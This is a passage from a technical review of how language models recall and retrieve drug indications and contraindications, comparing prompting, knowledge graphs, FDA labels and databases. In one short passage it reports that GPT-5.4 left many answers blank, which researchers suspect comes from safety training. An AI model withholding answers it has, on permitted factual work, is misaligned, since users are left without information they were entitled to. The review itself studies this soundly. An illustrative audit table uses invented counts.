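The largest model was right on 84.2 per cent of the indications that Wikipedia mentions and 42.9 per cent of those it omits. For contraindications, the figures were 40.0 and 26.2 per cent. The contraindication scores were close to chance even when the models were offered the answer, which suggests that they never stored most of the contraindications.

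But scarcity in text can't be the whole explanation, because the model did much worse on contraindications than on indications even when Wikipedia mentioned the fact. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles give a drug's uses at the start and leave its dangers to long lists. The test's wording may also be part of the reason. Its questions are about which patients "must not be given" the drug, and a model could have stored a side effect correctly without linking it to those words. The developers of these models don't publish their training text, so the link between Wikipedia and the scores is only a correlation.

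The researchers also repeated the questions with text supplied, using three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and the harder version of the test, which allows the answer "not enough information". When the text mentioned the right disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points for contraindications and 11.1 for indications. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models use written facts about safety as well as they use written facts about benefits.

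In the final scores, with the disease mentioned in the text, the three models averaged 88 per cent on indications but only 46 per cent on contraindications. They chose "not enough information" for 42 per cent of the contraindication questions. The models may have misread the text, but this answer could also reflect careful reading. If a passage lists a disease only as a side effect, it doesn't follow that patients who already have that disease must avoid the drug.

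When the text didn't mention the disease, accuracy fell by 8.9 points for contraindications and 11.3 for indications, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. Declining is sensible for a system that should rely on its sources, but it also means that irrelevant text can stop a model from giving answers it would otherwise have got right.

Finally, Rayeed and colleagues took the passages from FDA labels instead of Wikipedia and PubMed. On the 135 contraindication questions where the label mentioned the condition, accuracy rose from 40.0 to 55.8 per cent, which is the 15.8-point gain they report for sending safety questions to labels. On the other 211 contraindication questions, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Across all 346, the gain was 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. Labels also lowered accuracy on indications by 6.6 points, so they are a poor replacement for other text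 on questions about what a drug treats.

Even the 15.8-point gain may be hard to reproduce in practice, because the researchers built each passage around mentions of the right answer. A search program can do the same if a doctor asks whether a patient with myasthenia gravis can take ciprofloxacin, since the question names the condition. But if the doctor asks for every condition that rules out ciprofloxacin, the question doesn't name the conditions to search for.

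All the models in the study are small, and they had to answer without reasoning first. The results may not carry over to the most capable models, which are much larger and usually reason before they answer.

### Stored facts that models fail to produce

For frontier models, the best evidence comes from tests of general knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts at either task.

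A fact counted as known only if the model answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two were wordings of a direct question and two were wordings of a reverse question. A model that always got three of them right but failed the fourth would not count as knowing the fact. The standard for counting a fact as stored is much lower, so some of the gap between stored and known facts comes from the definitions.

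Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet frontier models could not reliably produce 26 to 34 per cent of the facts without reasoning, and 11 to 12 per cent with reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly known. It recovered at most about 20 per cent of the facts that were not stored, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

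Small models more often failed because they hadn't stored the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85 per cent in the model with 1 billion weights to 23 per cent in the one with 27 billion. Rayeed and colleagues mostly tested models in this size range, where unstored facts are still common, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Rare facts were harder to access even when the model had stored them. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-viewed fifth. But without reasoning it could produce only 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Reasoning helped more with the rare facts.

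It also mattered whether a question followed the order of the original text or reversed it, a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 got 82.9 per cent right when asked in that order and 74.0 per cent in reverse. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. For most models, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple choice.

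This weakness matters for lists of drugs, because labels and encyclopedia articles start with the drug, while a doctor usually starts with the disease.

### Do general facts stand in for drug facts?

Findings about general knowledge probably apply to well-known drug facts, such as metformin's use in type 2 diabetes, but this is much less certain for rarer ones. Calderon and colleagues tested only facts that appear in Wikipedia, and they warn that their findings may not apply to other text. Wikipedia's drug articles mention fewer than one in ten of the contraindications that Rayeed and colleagues checked, so a model could store nearly all of Wikipedia and still lack most of these facts.

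Some of the missing facts may have reached frontier models from other sources, such as FDA labels. These are public, and several manufacturers of the same drug may each publish one. But in *FDARxBench* (2026), a test built on FDA labels, models on average answered only 22 per cent of single-fact questions correctly from memory, and the smaller open-weight models did worst. When the prompt included the right passage, accuracy was about 78 to 82 per cent.

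*FDARxBench* takes the models' low scores from memory as a sign that they have not stored the drug labels. The scores are consistent with that but don't prove it, because a model can fail a direct question either because it never stored the fact or because the fact is hard to access. Applying Calderon and colleagues' method to drug labels could settle this, and they suggest that it may work for other collections of text. Until then, it is reasonable to expect rare drug facts to be hard for frontier models to access, but not to assume that the models have stored 95 per cent of them.

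### Choosing a remedy

If a model never stored a fact, the practical fix is to supply it from a label or database. A developer could instead train the model on more text or switch to a larger one, but the Qwen2.5 results suggest that size alone does little to help with facts that rarely appear in text. The program also has to fetch the right part of the source. In *FDARxBench*, models averaged only 53 per cent accuracy when given the whole label, even though it contains everything in the shorter passage.

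If the model stored the fact but can't access it, the easiest remedy to try first is reasoning, followed by a better prompt. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning by default when they answer from memory, and that further training can improve this. Fine-tuning on a specialised subject can instead make access worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), it cut a model's score on open general-knowledge questions from 65.0 to 44.0 per cent. Scores on two multiple-choice tests, one of them medical, held steady or rose slightly, so a developer who checked only those would miss the drop.

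When a model misreads a question, the remedy is a clearer question or an instruction that lets the model challenge a false assumption. Adding a database may not help much, since the models that compared acetaminophen with Tylenol already had the fact they needed.

A stored fact can also be out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) introduced a set of questions to measure how much outdated medical knowledge models hold. If a model has stored outdated advice, improving its recall will only make it give the old answer more reliably, so it needs a current source.

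A developer can't run five tests for every question a doctor asks, but can run them on a sample of the facts a model misses. Testing a frontier model on all 2,150 facts cost Calderon and colleagues about $500. If the model has stored most of the facts it misses, reasoning and better prompts may recover many of them without a database. For contraindications, where one omission can seriously harm a patient, it makes sense to supply the fact anyway, because doing so helps whether the model never stored it or failed to access it.

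## How much better prompts recover

Most studies of treatment advice use plain prompts. In the review by Medeiros Neto and colleagues, only two of the 42 studies told the model to work in steps, and only one gave it a worked example. A low score in such a study may reflect the prompt as much as the model's knowledge. A developer can give the model a role, specify the form of the answer, show it worked examples, ask it to reason, ask the same question several times, or split the question into smaller ones, all without adding medical facts.

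### Roles, formats and examples

A role instruction, such as "You are an experienced pharmacist", does little to improve answers to factual questions. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a test in which a model scored about 30 per cent on hard science questions with or without the role of a physics expert. In another test, of 2,410 questions, expert roles made no significant difference.

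The form of the answer matters more. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) turned multiple-choice medical questions into open ones and asked for either one answer or a ranked list. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer 49 per cent of the time when it could name only one, and included it in 68 per cent of its lists. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, but the model had no options to choose from, so it could often produce the right answer itself but put something else first.

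Gemini's lists averaged only 3.4 items, and most models gave between two and five. A list of three can't cover ten suitable drugs, even if the model knows all ten. Asking for a longer list is probably the easiest way to raise recall, though it also makes wrong entries more likely. With small models, it can lead to very long, repetitive lists. MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, averaged 95 items per list, and more than 480 when the prompt also asked for reasoning, many of them repeats.

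Worked examples are solved questions that the developer places before the real one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance*, tried them on 219 multiple-choice questions from two pharmacy schools about critical care drugs. With examples that included the reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 71.5 to as much as 77.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from the first example.

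For 120 of the questions, the researchers also had scores from pharmacy students:

| | Questions of fact | Questions applying facts to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-4, five worked examples | 91% | 67% |
| Students | 84% | 80% |

Only 51 of the 219 questions in the full set were questions of fact, so the rise from 84 to 91 per cent is at most four questions. The models in this study, which also included GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are several generations old.

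Adding examples to a prompt can also lower accuracy. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found that MedGemma's accuracy on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams fell from 47.6 to 35.7 per cent when the prompt included three examples. With the examples, the model chose certain option letters more often, regardless of the options' content.

Developers can choose examples to suit each question. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Medprompt, a method that picks the solved questions most similar to the new one as examples. According to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Medprompt scored 90.2 per cent on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 81.4 per cent for a prompt with five examples. But a similar question may contain the fact the model lacks. For a question about ciprofloxacin and myasthenia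 gravis, a solved example about levofloxacin, a closely related drug, would reveal most of the answer. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* describes a prompt that shows the model a complete patient case with its correct medication plan before presenting a new patient. The example case teaches the model both the format of a plan and which drugs experts chose for that case.

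### Reasoning, repeating and splitting

The usual way to ask a model to reason is to add "Let us think step by step". In the pharmacy study by Yang and colleagues, adding only this sentence kept GPT-4 at 71 per cent and improved none of the other models. MedGemma scored 5.7 points lower with a similar instruction. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that reasoning corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right ones wrong. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly identified atropine as the antidote, then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse.

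Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning brings out many stored facts, but they tested models trained to reason, with reasoning switched on and off. Asking a model that already reasons to reason more has much less effect, which explains the apparent conflict with these results. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points.

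*Beyond Questions* (2026) comes closer to the task of listing drugs, because the models had to write down facts about a named thing without being told which ones. GPT-5.4's F1 score changed little across three levels of reasoning effort (0.378, 0.403 and 0.398). Claude Opus did gain from more effort, mainly because it left fewer entries blank, with 90 of 500 blank at low effort and 15 at high effort.

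Low recall in such a test can reflect caution rather than a lack of knowledge. When asked about 100 people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of them. Its precision was 81.6 per cent, but its recall was only 13.5 per cent. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model withhold answers. If a model is similarly cautious about naming drugs, telling it that a pharmacist will check every entry might raise recall without adding any medical facts.

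A developer can also ask the same question several times and combine the answers, usually by a vote when there is a single right answer. Yang and colleagues gained about 2 points by voting over five runs. Asking MedGemma with the options in four different orders and taking the majority answer gained about 4 points.

For a list of drugs, the developer has to choose between keeping every drug that any run names and keeping only those that most runs name. Suppose the model names a particular drug in one run out of five, on average, and the runs are independent:

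```
kept if any of 5 runs names it:      1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67
kept if at least 3 of 5 runs do:     10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.06
```

Pooling the runs recovers a drug that the model only sometimes names, while voting almost always removes it. Pooling also tends to include a wrong drug that the model names one time in five, so it raises recall but lowers precision. Gekhman and colleagues measured how much pooling could recover by sampling up to 100 answers per question and counting a question as solved if any of them was right. With many samples, switching on reasoning nearly doubled the share of solved questions in some cases. But a doctor has no answer key to show which of the 100 answers is right. Pooling also can't recover a drug that the model has no chance of naming.

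Splitting the task means replacing one broad question with several narrow ones. To find every drug for high blood pressure, a developer might first ask for the classes of drug that lower it, then for the drugs in each class. Each answer is short, so the model is less likely to stop too early, and the class name may help it recall the drugs.

### The case against relying on prompts

All these techniques work with what the model already has. The argument against relying on them runs as follows:

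1. A prompt without new facts changes only how the model uses its stored knowledge.
2. The model has not stored some drug facts and cannot infer them from what it has stored.
3. Therefore no such prompt can supply those facts, except by a lucky guess.

The first premise is easy to misapply because a prompt can contain medical facts without anyone noticing. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) distinguishes prompts that trigger a model's knowledge from prompts that inject knowledge, and describes injection as a way of grounding the answer. In its example, a doctor gives the model the current evidence on a treatment and asks it to explain that evidence to patients. The model processes a fact the same way whether a doctor types it or a program fetches it.

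A prompt that contains the missing fact is a form of grounding, so its success does not count against the argument for grounding. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots*, a review, covers a study in which De Jesus and colleagues put patient information leaflets into the prompt, which reduced critical medication errors more than standard prompts did. The review lists this among prompting techniques, but the leaflets gave the model the facts it needed.

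In *Beyond Elicitation*, Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) tested the first premise more directly. They ran three programs that automatically rewrite a prompt to raise a model's score, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on 15 sets of questions that require specialist knowledge. When the original instruction was clear, the rewritten prompts brought small gains or even losses. At each step they also retested the questions that had led to the rewrite, and the new prompt raised accuracy on them by less than 20 points on average. Some prompts did better on the validation questions without fixing the original errors.

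Xu and colleagues then built a program that adds missing facts to the prompt. A second model is given the questions the first one got wrong, along with the right answers, and identifies and writes in the missing knowledge. This beat the older methods by about 6 points on average. The added facts come from a language model, not a checked source, so in medicine someone would still have to verify them.

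The second premise is harder to assess because nobody has measured how many drug facts are missing from frontier models' weights. The clearest examples are recent facts, since a model whose training ended in June cannot have stored an approval granted the following September.

### Inferring uses from mechanisms

A model may be able to work out a drug's use that it hasn't stored. If it knows that a mutation in the BRAF gene drives some melanomas, and that vemurafenib blocks the protein the mutated gene makes, it can suggest vemurafenib for those melanomas without having read that doctors use it. This is the best reply to the second premise, and it reduces the number of facts that prompting can't recover.

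A drug's mechanism only shows that it might work. A drug can act on the right target and still fail in trials, and its mechanism doesn't show whether the FDA has approved it. A mechanism alone can't establish a contraindication either, because that requires a known hazard. A model can use mechanisms to propose candidates, but somebody has to check them against trial results and regulatory records.

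Models also seem to rarely infer facts they haven't stored. Calderon and colleagues found some facts that a model failed to reproduce in their storage tests but got right after reasoning. But they consider these less reliable than stored facts, because the model may have guessed or the tests may have missed something it had stored.

Inference is also hard to tell from memory, because a prompt about a disease's mechanism may just remind the model of drugs it has already read about. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts a model wrote while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into a new prompt with reasoning switched off. A short list of these facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

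### DrugKLM

The largest gain from prompting on a drug list comes from DrugKLM, a system for drug repurposing, or finding new uses for existing drugs. In *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization*, Wei, Day and colleagues (2026) tested whether DrugKLM could find the known uses listed in PharmacotherapyDB, a physician-compiled catalog of 1,145 indications for 91 diseases, or about 12.6 per disease.

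DrugKLM collects candidate drugs in two ways. In the first, one prompt asks a language model to break the disease down into mechanisms, such as faulty genes or disrupted processes. For each mechanism, a second prompt asks for up to 50 single drugs that act on it, with a brief explanation for each drug. Neither prompt includes facts from a database.

The other candidates come from PrimeKG, the graph that Rayeed and colleagues also used. Instead of reading off the edges, Wei and colleagues train a model that represents every drug, disease and relation as two sets of numbers, which can be pictured as distances from a center and angles around it. The distance reflects how general or specific something is, and the angle separates things at the same level. For a disease and a drug joined by the relation "indication", the score is:

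```
score = − ‖disease distance × relation distance − drug distance‖
        − λ × ‖sin((disease angle + relation angle − drug angle) / 2)‖
```

The double bars stand for the overall size of a set of differences, and λ sets how much weight the angles get. The closer both terms are to zero, the better the drug fits. Training adjusts the numbers so that edges in the graph score higher than random pairs. The program then returns the 100 drugs with the best scores. A second version gives more weight to edges that more PubMed articles support.

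| Method | Recall | Indications found |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 14.15% | 162 |
| Two-step mechanism prompt | 60.26% | 690 |
| Graph model | 57.03% | 653 |
| Graph model weighted by articles | 62.18% | 712 |
| Both graph models | 67.86% | 777 |
| Two-step prompt and both graph models | 81.05% | 928 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages. All six come out as whole numbers, which suggests that Wei and colleagues calculated recall over all the indications together rather than averaging it across diseases.

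The overlap between the methods also follows from the table:

```
found only by the two-step prompt = 81.05 − 67.86         = 13.19%  (151)
found only by the graph models    = 81.05 − 60.26         = 20.79%  (238)
found by both                     = 60.26 + 67.86 − 81.05 = 47.07%  (539)
found by neither                  = 100 − 81.05           = 18.95%  (217)
```

On these figures, a better prompt recovered 528 of the 983 indications that the plain prompt had missed, without supplying any new facts. Someone who had seen only the 14 per cent might have concluded that GPT-4 knew very little about drug treatment. The graph models then added 238 indications, a substantial gain but smaller than the gain from the prompt.

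### How far to trust the comparison

The methods returned drug lists of different lengths. The plain graph model gave 100 drugs per disease. The two-step prompt could give 50 per mechanism, so a disease with four mechanisms could have up to 200. Wei and colleagues don't report how many drugs the single prompt produced. If it gave five per disease, its recall could not have exceeded 40 per cent even if every drug was correct. Some of the jump from 14 to 60 per cent may therefore come from asking for more drugs rather than from the mechanisms. A single prompt for 200 drugs would have been a fairer comparison.

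The paper doesn't report precision either, but its figures allow an estimate for the plain graph model. That model returned 9,100 candidates for 91 diseases, and 653 of them were on the reference list, a precision of about 7 per cent. Even a perfect method would have reached only about 13 per cent with 100 candidates per disease. Low precision matters less for repurposing, which looks for uses that aren't yet on any list, but a doctor who needs a prescription would have to pick out about seven established drugs from 100. DrugKLM also scores and ranks its candidates, but the 81 per cent is for the whole pool, and the paper doesn't report how many of the known drugs reach the top ten or twenty.

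The graph models may also have been trained on the indications used to test them. PrimeKG contains indication edges, and Wei and colleagues do not describe removing the tested ones before training or say how many of the 1,145 are in PrimeKG. If most of them are, the graph models were largely retrieving answers from their training data. That would undermine a claim to predict new uses, but it matters less for grounding, because a drug database is supposed to contain the answer. The paper does not compare the models with a simple lookup that lists the drugs with an indication edge to each disease in PrimeKG. This lookup would show how many of the 1,145 the graph contains, and its lists would probably have far fewer wrong entries. GPT-4 may have had a similar advantage, since PharmacotherapyDB is freely available online.

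The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 lacked the 238 indications that only the graph models found. It may have stored many of them but listed other drugs first, or the mechanism prompt may have steered it away from drugs that only relieve symptoms. Asking GPT-4 about each indication directly would help settle this. Newer models might also name more of them, since GPT-4 dates from 2023.

Wei and colleagues also compared DrugKLM with TxGNN, a neural network that predicts links between drugs and diseases from a graph. TxGNN's trained weights aren't public, so they used its website, and tested only 13 diseases, 10 of them cancers. DrugKLM found 78.47 per cent of the known indications and TxGNN found 61.24 per cent. They again don't report how many drugs each system listed, so part of the 17-point difference may be because DrugKLM listed more. The test also consisted mostly of common diseases,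 whereas TxGNN is designed for rare and little-studied ones.

Specialists then reviewed each system's top 30 drugs for five cancers. DrugKLM's lists had more drugs with supportive evidence for the given cancer and more that target a specific mechanism. TxGNN's lists had more of the older chemotherapy drugs that doctors use for many cancers.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped the ranking. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a fixed points system, DrugKLM's scores matched patient survival data less well, and the drop was larger than when they removed any one source of evidence. But the match was weak even before this change, with a correlation of −0.149, so the scores accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the survival measure.

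### Better prompts for a model with search

More detailed prompts did not improve the results of GPT-4o, a later model, in *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks* (Sze and Hassoun, 2025). Sze and Hassoun gave it eight tasks from a published guide to PubChem, a public database of chemicals, and told it to use only PubChem. GPT-4o could search the web, so it did not have to rely on stored knowledge. On the task closest to a drug list, it named 7 of the 14 drugs that act on a particular gene. It gave partial answers to two other tasks and failed the remaining five.

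Sze and Hassoun then reworded the prompts, added definitions and repeated the instruction to use only PubChem. None of the eight answers became more accurate. In one task, GPT-4o had to find compounds similar to the blood pressure drug losartan that also met a standard set of limits on properties such as molecular weight. The new prompt spelled out the limits, but GPT-4o still could not filter the compounds correctly. In another task, the new prompt led it to invent data. It also kept citing Wikipedia. The limits were in the prompt and the database was online, so GPT-4o failed to use information that was available.

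GPT-4o improved only when it was asked to write a web link that queries PubChem directly, instead of answering the question itself. Its links were correct for three of the five tasks that PubChem supports through such links. Most of the tasks GPT-4o was tested on involve chemical structures rather than treatments, and the model is now old, so its scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

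## Choosing a drug source and querying it

In the PubChem tests, GPT-4o did better at writing a query for the database than at answering the question directly. This suggests letting the model interpret the question and having a database supply the drugs. The developer then has to choose a database and decide how a program should get from a doctor's question to the right entries in it.

### What the sources hold

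Programs can search the text of official US drug labels through openFDA, a public FDA service. DrugCentral stores much of this information in coded pairs of drugs and conditions. PrimeKG, Hetionet and SPOKE are knowledge graphs that combine such pairs with data on genes, proteins and symptoms. Specialists write treatment guidelines to recommend drugs for particular kinds of patients.

| Source | What it records | Who maintains it | How fast it changes |
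|---|---|---|---|
| Labels through openFDA | Full label text, by section | Manufacturers and the FDA | Continuously |
| DrugCentral | 11,775 indications, 27,671 contraindications, 2,542 off-label uses | University of New Mexico | New drugs on approval, market status yearly |
| PrimeKG | 9,388 indications, 30,675 contraindications, 2,568 off-label uses | Harvard researchers | Data from March to June 2021 |
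| Hetionet | Drugs, genes and 137 diseases | Academic researchers | Released in 2017 |
| SPOKE | Drugs, proteins and about 11,700 diseases | University of California, San Francisco | Rebuilt weekly |
| Guidelines | Preferred drugs for each kind of patient, in prose | Specialist societies | From several times a year to once in several years |

The DrugCentral counts come from *Exploring DrugCentral*, and Hetionet's disease count comes from *Comic*, a study of drug repurposing. The PrimeKG counts are half those in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023), because that paper's table lists every edge twice, once in each direction.

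Labels are the most current source, but one drug can have many of them. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* explains that a drug can have a separate label for each manufacturer, dosage form and route of administration. According to *A review of SARS-CoV-2 drug repurposing*, DrugCentral holds 112,359 FDA labels and 4,927 active ingredients, or about 23 labels per ingredient. The first ten results of a search for labels that mention high blood pressure may therefore cover only two or three drugs.

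DrugCentral's curators have added new entries by hand from drug labels since 2012. In *DrugCentral 2021 supports drug discovery and repositioning*, they say they will add drugs as soon as regulators publish an approval. But only about 65 per cent of the 2,497 terms that DrugCentral uses for indications have an entry in a standard medical vocabulary. A program that looks up conditions by standard code will miss any drug that DrugCentral lists only under the other terms.

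PrimeKG takes its links between drugs and diseases from DrugCentral, so finding a link in both does not independently confirm it. Chandak and colleagues downloaded the DrugCentral data on June 1, 2021, so any drug approved since then is missing unless the developer rebuilds the graph. Drug-disease links make up about 1 per cent of PrimeKG's 4 million edges. Most of the others record which genes are active in which tissues and which drugs interact.

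Hetionet combines 29 public sources, according to *Applying precision medicine principles to the management of multimorbidity*, but it covers only 137 diseases, too few for general use. SPOKE is much larger. In *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a version with about 44.7 million entries, 39.5 million of them proteins. SPOKE is rebuilt weekly, but this helps only if the application uses the latest version. Bellucci, Gu and colleagues published their paper in September 2026 but ran their main tests on a version from September 2025 so that others could reproduce them.

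Guidelines are the only source in the table that routinely ranks drugs by which to try first. The "clinical guidelines" mentioned in the PrimeKG paper are text descriptions of drugs and diseases, some of them from the Mayo Clinic's website. A developer who wants guideline advice has to add the guideline itself, as Brown and colleagues did for lung cancer, and replace it whenever a new version appears.

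### When a table is enough

A question about one drug and one relation, such as whether metformin is approved for polycystic ovary syndrome, needs only one row of a table, and listing every drug for a disease needs only the rows for that disease. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, a study of US patients, used DrugCentral's pairs for 348 drugs and 474 conditions to check 1.6 million prescriptions against the medical conditions of 46,770 people. It identified off-label and contraindicated prescriptions without needing a graph. A table is also easier than a graph for a pharmacist to inspect and correct.

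A graph is worth its cost when the answer depends on something between the drug and the disease, usually a protein that the drug acts on. In *Knowledge graph–based thought*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an example from their cancer graph. Carteolol and propranolol both block a protein called ADRB1, and doctors use propranolol for hemangiomas, which are benign growths of blood vessels:

```
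carteolol --blocks--> ADRB1 <--blocks-- propranolol --treats--> hemangioma
```

A program can follow this path and propose carteolol for hemangiomas. That proposal is more useful to a researcher than to a prescribing doctor, who benefits more from paths that reveal drug interactions. For example, Xolremdi, a drug for a rare immune disease, blocks the enzyme that clears Prozac from the body, so a path linking the two drugs through that enzyme is a reason not to combine them.

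Much of the work of building a knowledge graph is reconciling how its sources separate one disease from another. Chandak and colleagues found 192 entries for subtypes of autism in one medical vocabulary, 37 in another and 6 in a third. For PrimeKG, they grouped 22,236 disease terms into 17,080 diseases. If a group contains two conditions with different treatments, a query for one will also return the other's drugs.

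### Auditing a source

A developer can check a source before building anything on it. The first step is to draw a random sample of facts from the reference list, say 200 pairs of a drug and a condition it treats. Someone then looks up each pair, first by standard code and then by hand under other names, and records the result. The counts below are invented:

| Result | Meaning | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
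| Present | The right edge exists | 164 |
| Missing | No edge under any name | 20 |
| Outdated | The edge is absent or obsolete because the facts changed after the download | 12 |
| Wrong | The edge has the wrong relation, such as "off-label" for an approved use | 4 |

Coverage is 164 out of 200, or 0.82, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.77 to 0.87. Each of the other rows needs a different remedy. Outdated edges need a newer download, missing edges need a second source, and wrong edges need correcting by hand.

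This sample can't reveal drugs the source lists wrongly, because every pair in it comes from the reference list. To find those, the developer has to draw a second sample from the source and check it against current labels. If 10 of 200 sampled indication edges were wrong, that rate would imply roughly 470 wrong indications in PrimeKG.

An audit of PrimeKG also needs a reference list from a source other than DrugCentral. Contraindications need a separate audit, because a missing one can leave an unsafe drug on the list of suggested drugs.

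Checking a few well-known facts also helps confirm that the relations have the right names. Chandak and colleagues write that they extracted 26,698 indications and 8,642 contraindications from DrugCentral, but their finished graph has about three times as many contraindications as indications. The two labels are probably swapped in the paper's text. If they were swapped in the data, a search for drugs that treat a disease would return drugs that are contraindicated for it.

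### Treatment links written by language models

If an audit finds gaps, a developer might ask a language model to fill them. Yao, Sannabhadti and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?*, tested this with GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Perplexity models. They gave each model the billing codes of 30 diseases and asked for the drugs that treat them, listed by their codes in ATC, an international drug classification. They compared the answers with 105,290 treatment links they had merged from several databases, including DrugCentral and PrimeKG.

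With the most detailed prompt, which also gave the disease's name, all four models named at least one listed drug for more than 90 per cent of the diseases, but their recall was only 0.007 to 0.015. The best recall in the study was 0.084, from a Perplexity model with the simplest prompt. Yao and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering is not enough and that models need grounding, but they leave testing grounding to future work.

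The recall figures almost certainly understate the models' medical knowledge. If an answer with three right drugs has a recall of 0.015, the reference list has 200 entries, and few conditions have 200 suitable drugs. The four collections merged into the graph had at most 47,205 treatment links in total, so translating them into billing and ATC codes more than doubled the number of links. One drug can also have several ATC codes, and two of the three prompts asked the models to recall codes without naming the disease. Recall also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt specified the most detailed level of ATC code, o3-mini's recall fell from 0.037 to 0.008, although its medical knowledge was the same.

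The abstract also reports conflicts with clinical guidelines, but the researchers compared the models only with the merged graph. A "conflict" in their results is therefore a drug that the graph doesn't list for that disease. It could be a dangerous suggestion or a good drug that the graph lacks, and someone would have to read the guidelines to find out which.

With the most detailed prompt, the two Perplexity models' lists overlapped at 0.85 on the Dice score, which has the same formula as F1, but no model's overlap with the graph reached 0.03. A developer who accepted any link that two models agreed on could therefore add many links that no database supports. The graph would then supply these links to the model as evidence, and a reader could no longer tell them from links that a curator had checked.

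### From a question to an answer

Suppose a doctor asks which blood pressure drugs are safe for a patient with second-degree AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical signaling. A grounded system usually answers in five steps, and each can fail in a different way.

**Extracting names.** The program first picks out "blood pressure" and "second-degree AV block". KG-RAG, an early system built on SPOKE, used GPT-3.5 for this (Soman, Rose and colleagues, 2024, *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*). This step typically fails by missing one of the names. If it misses the second, the answer is a sensible list of blood pressure drugs that never mentions AV block. The average overlap between KG-RAG's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.67 on questions with one disease to 0.40 on questions with two, though later steps may also have contributed to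 the drop.

**Linking names to entries.** Entity linking matches each name to an entry in the source, such as "blood pressure" to "hypertension". For drugs, a program can follow a chain of codes. *Integrating biomedical research and electronic health records* describes a chain from RxNorm, a standard list of US drug names, to the FDA's code for the active ingredient and then to an entry in DrugBank, a drug database. Linking that relies on exact spelling often fails completely. The system Feng and colleagues built returns nothing if a drug name has one wrong letter, though the empty result makes the failure easy to spot.

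Linking by similarity tolerates misspellings, but it always returns the nearest entry, even if the right one doesn't exist. A question about a rare form of diabetes might then produce a list of drugs for a common form, without any warning. Showing the user which entry the program chose makes this mistake visible.

**Selecting edges.** The program now has to choose which facts about hypertension and AV block to fetch. A query with the wrong relation or too strict a cutoff returns an empty list, or one that omits drugs any doctor would expect. The next four parts describe ways to choose these facts.

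**Turning edges into text.** KG-RAG uses a fixed rule to convert each edge into a short sentence, such as "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL". The typical error at this step is dropping a qualification. SPOKE's treatment edges record how far a drug has got in testing, and KG-RAG keeps those at phase 3, the last stage of trials before approval, or above. If the sentence omits the phase and states only that the drug "treats" the disease, the answer may present an experimental drug as an established one.

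Finally, the model writes its answer and cites the edges or labels it used. It may add a drug from memory or make a claim stronger than the source. A reader can detect both errors by comparing each statement with the cited text. In one example from *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the system advises against triamcinolone for a 12-year-old boy with patchy hair loss because the label lists hormonal side effects in children. DeepSeek-R1, a model without access to the label, replies that doctors apply the drug to the skin or inject it locally, so little reaches the rest of the body. The answer key counts that reply as wrong. But a listed risk is weaker than a contraindication, and the label alone can't settle whether the boy should have the drug.

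### Similarity search with neighbor expansion

KG-RAG starts from the disease's entry in SPOKE and fetches everything directly connected to it. It turns each connection into a sentence, then converts the sentences and the question into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It keeps a sentence only if its similarity to the question is at least 0.5 and higher than that of three quarters of the disease's other sentences. For most tasks, it also passes on at most 150 sentences.

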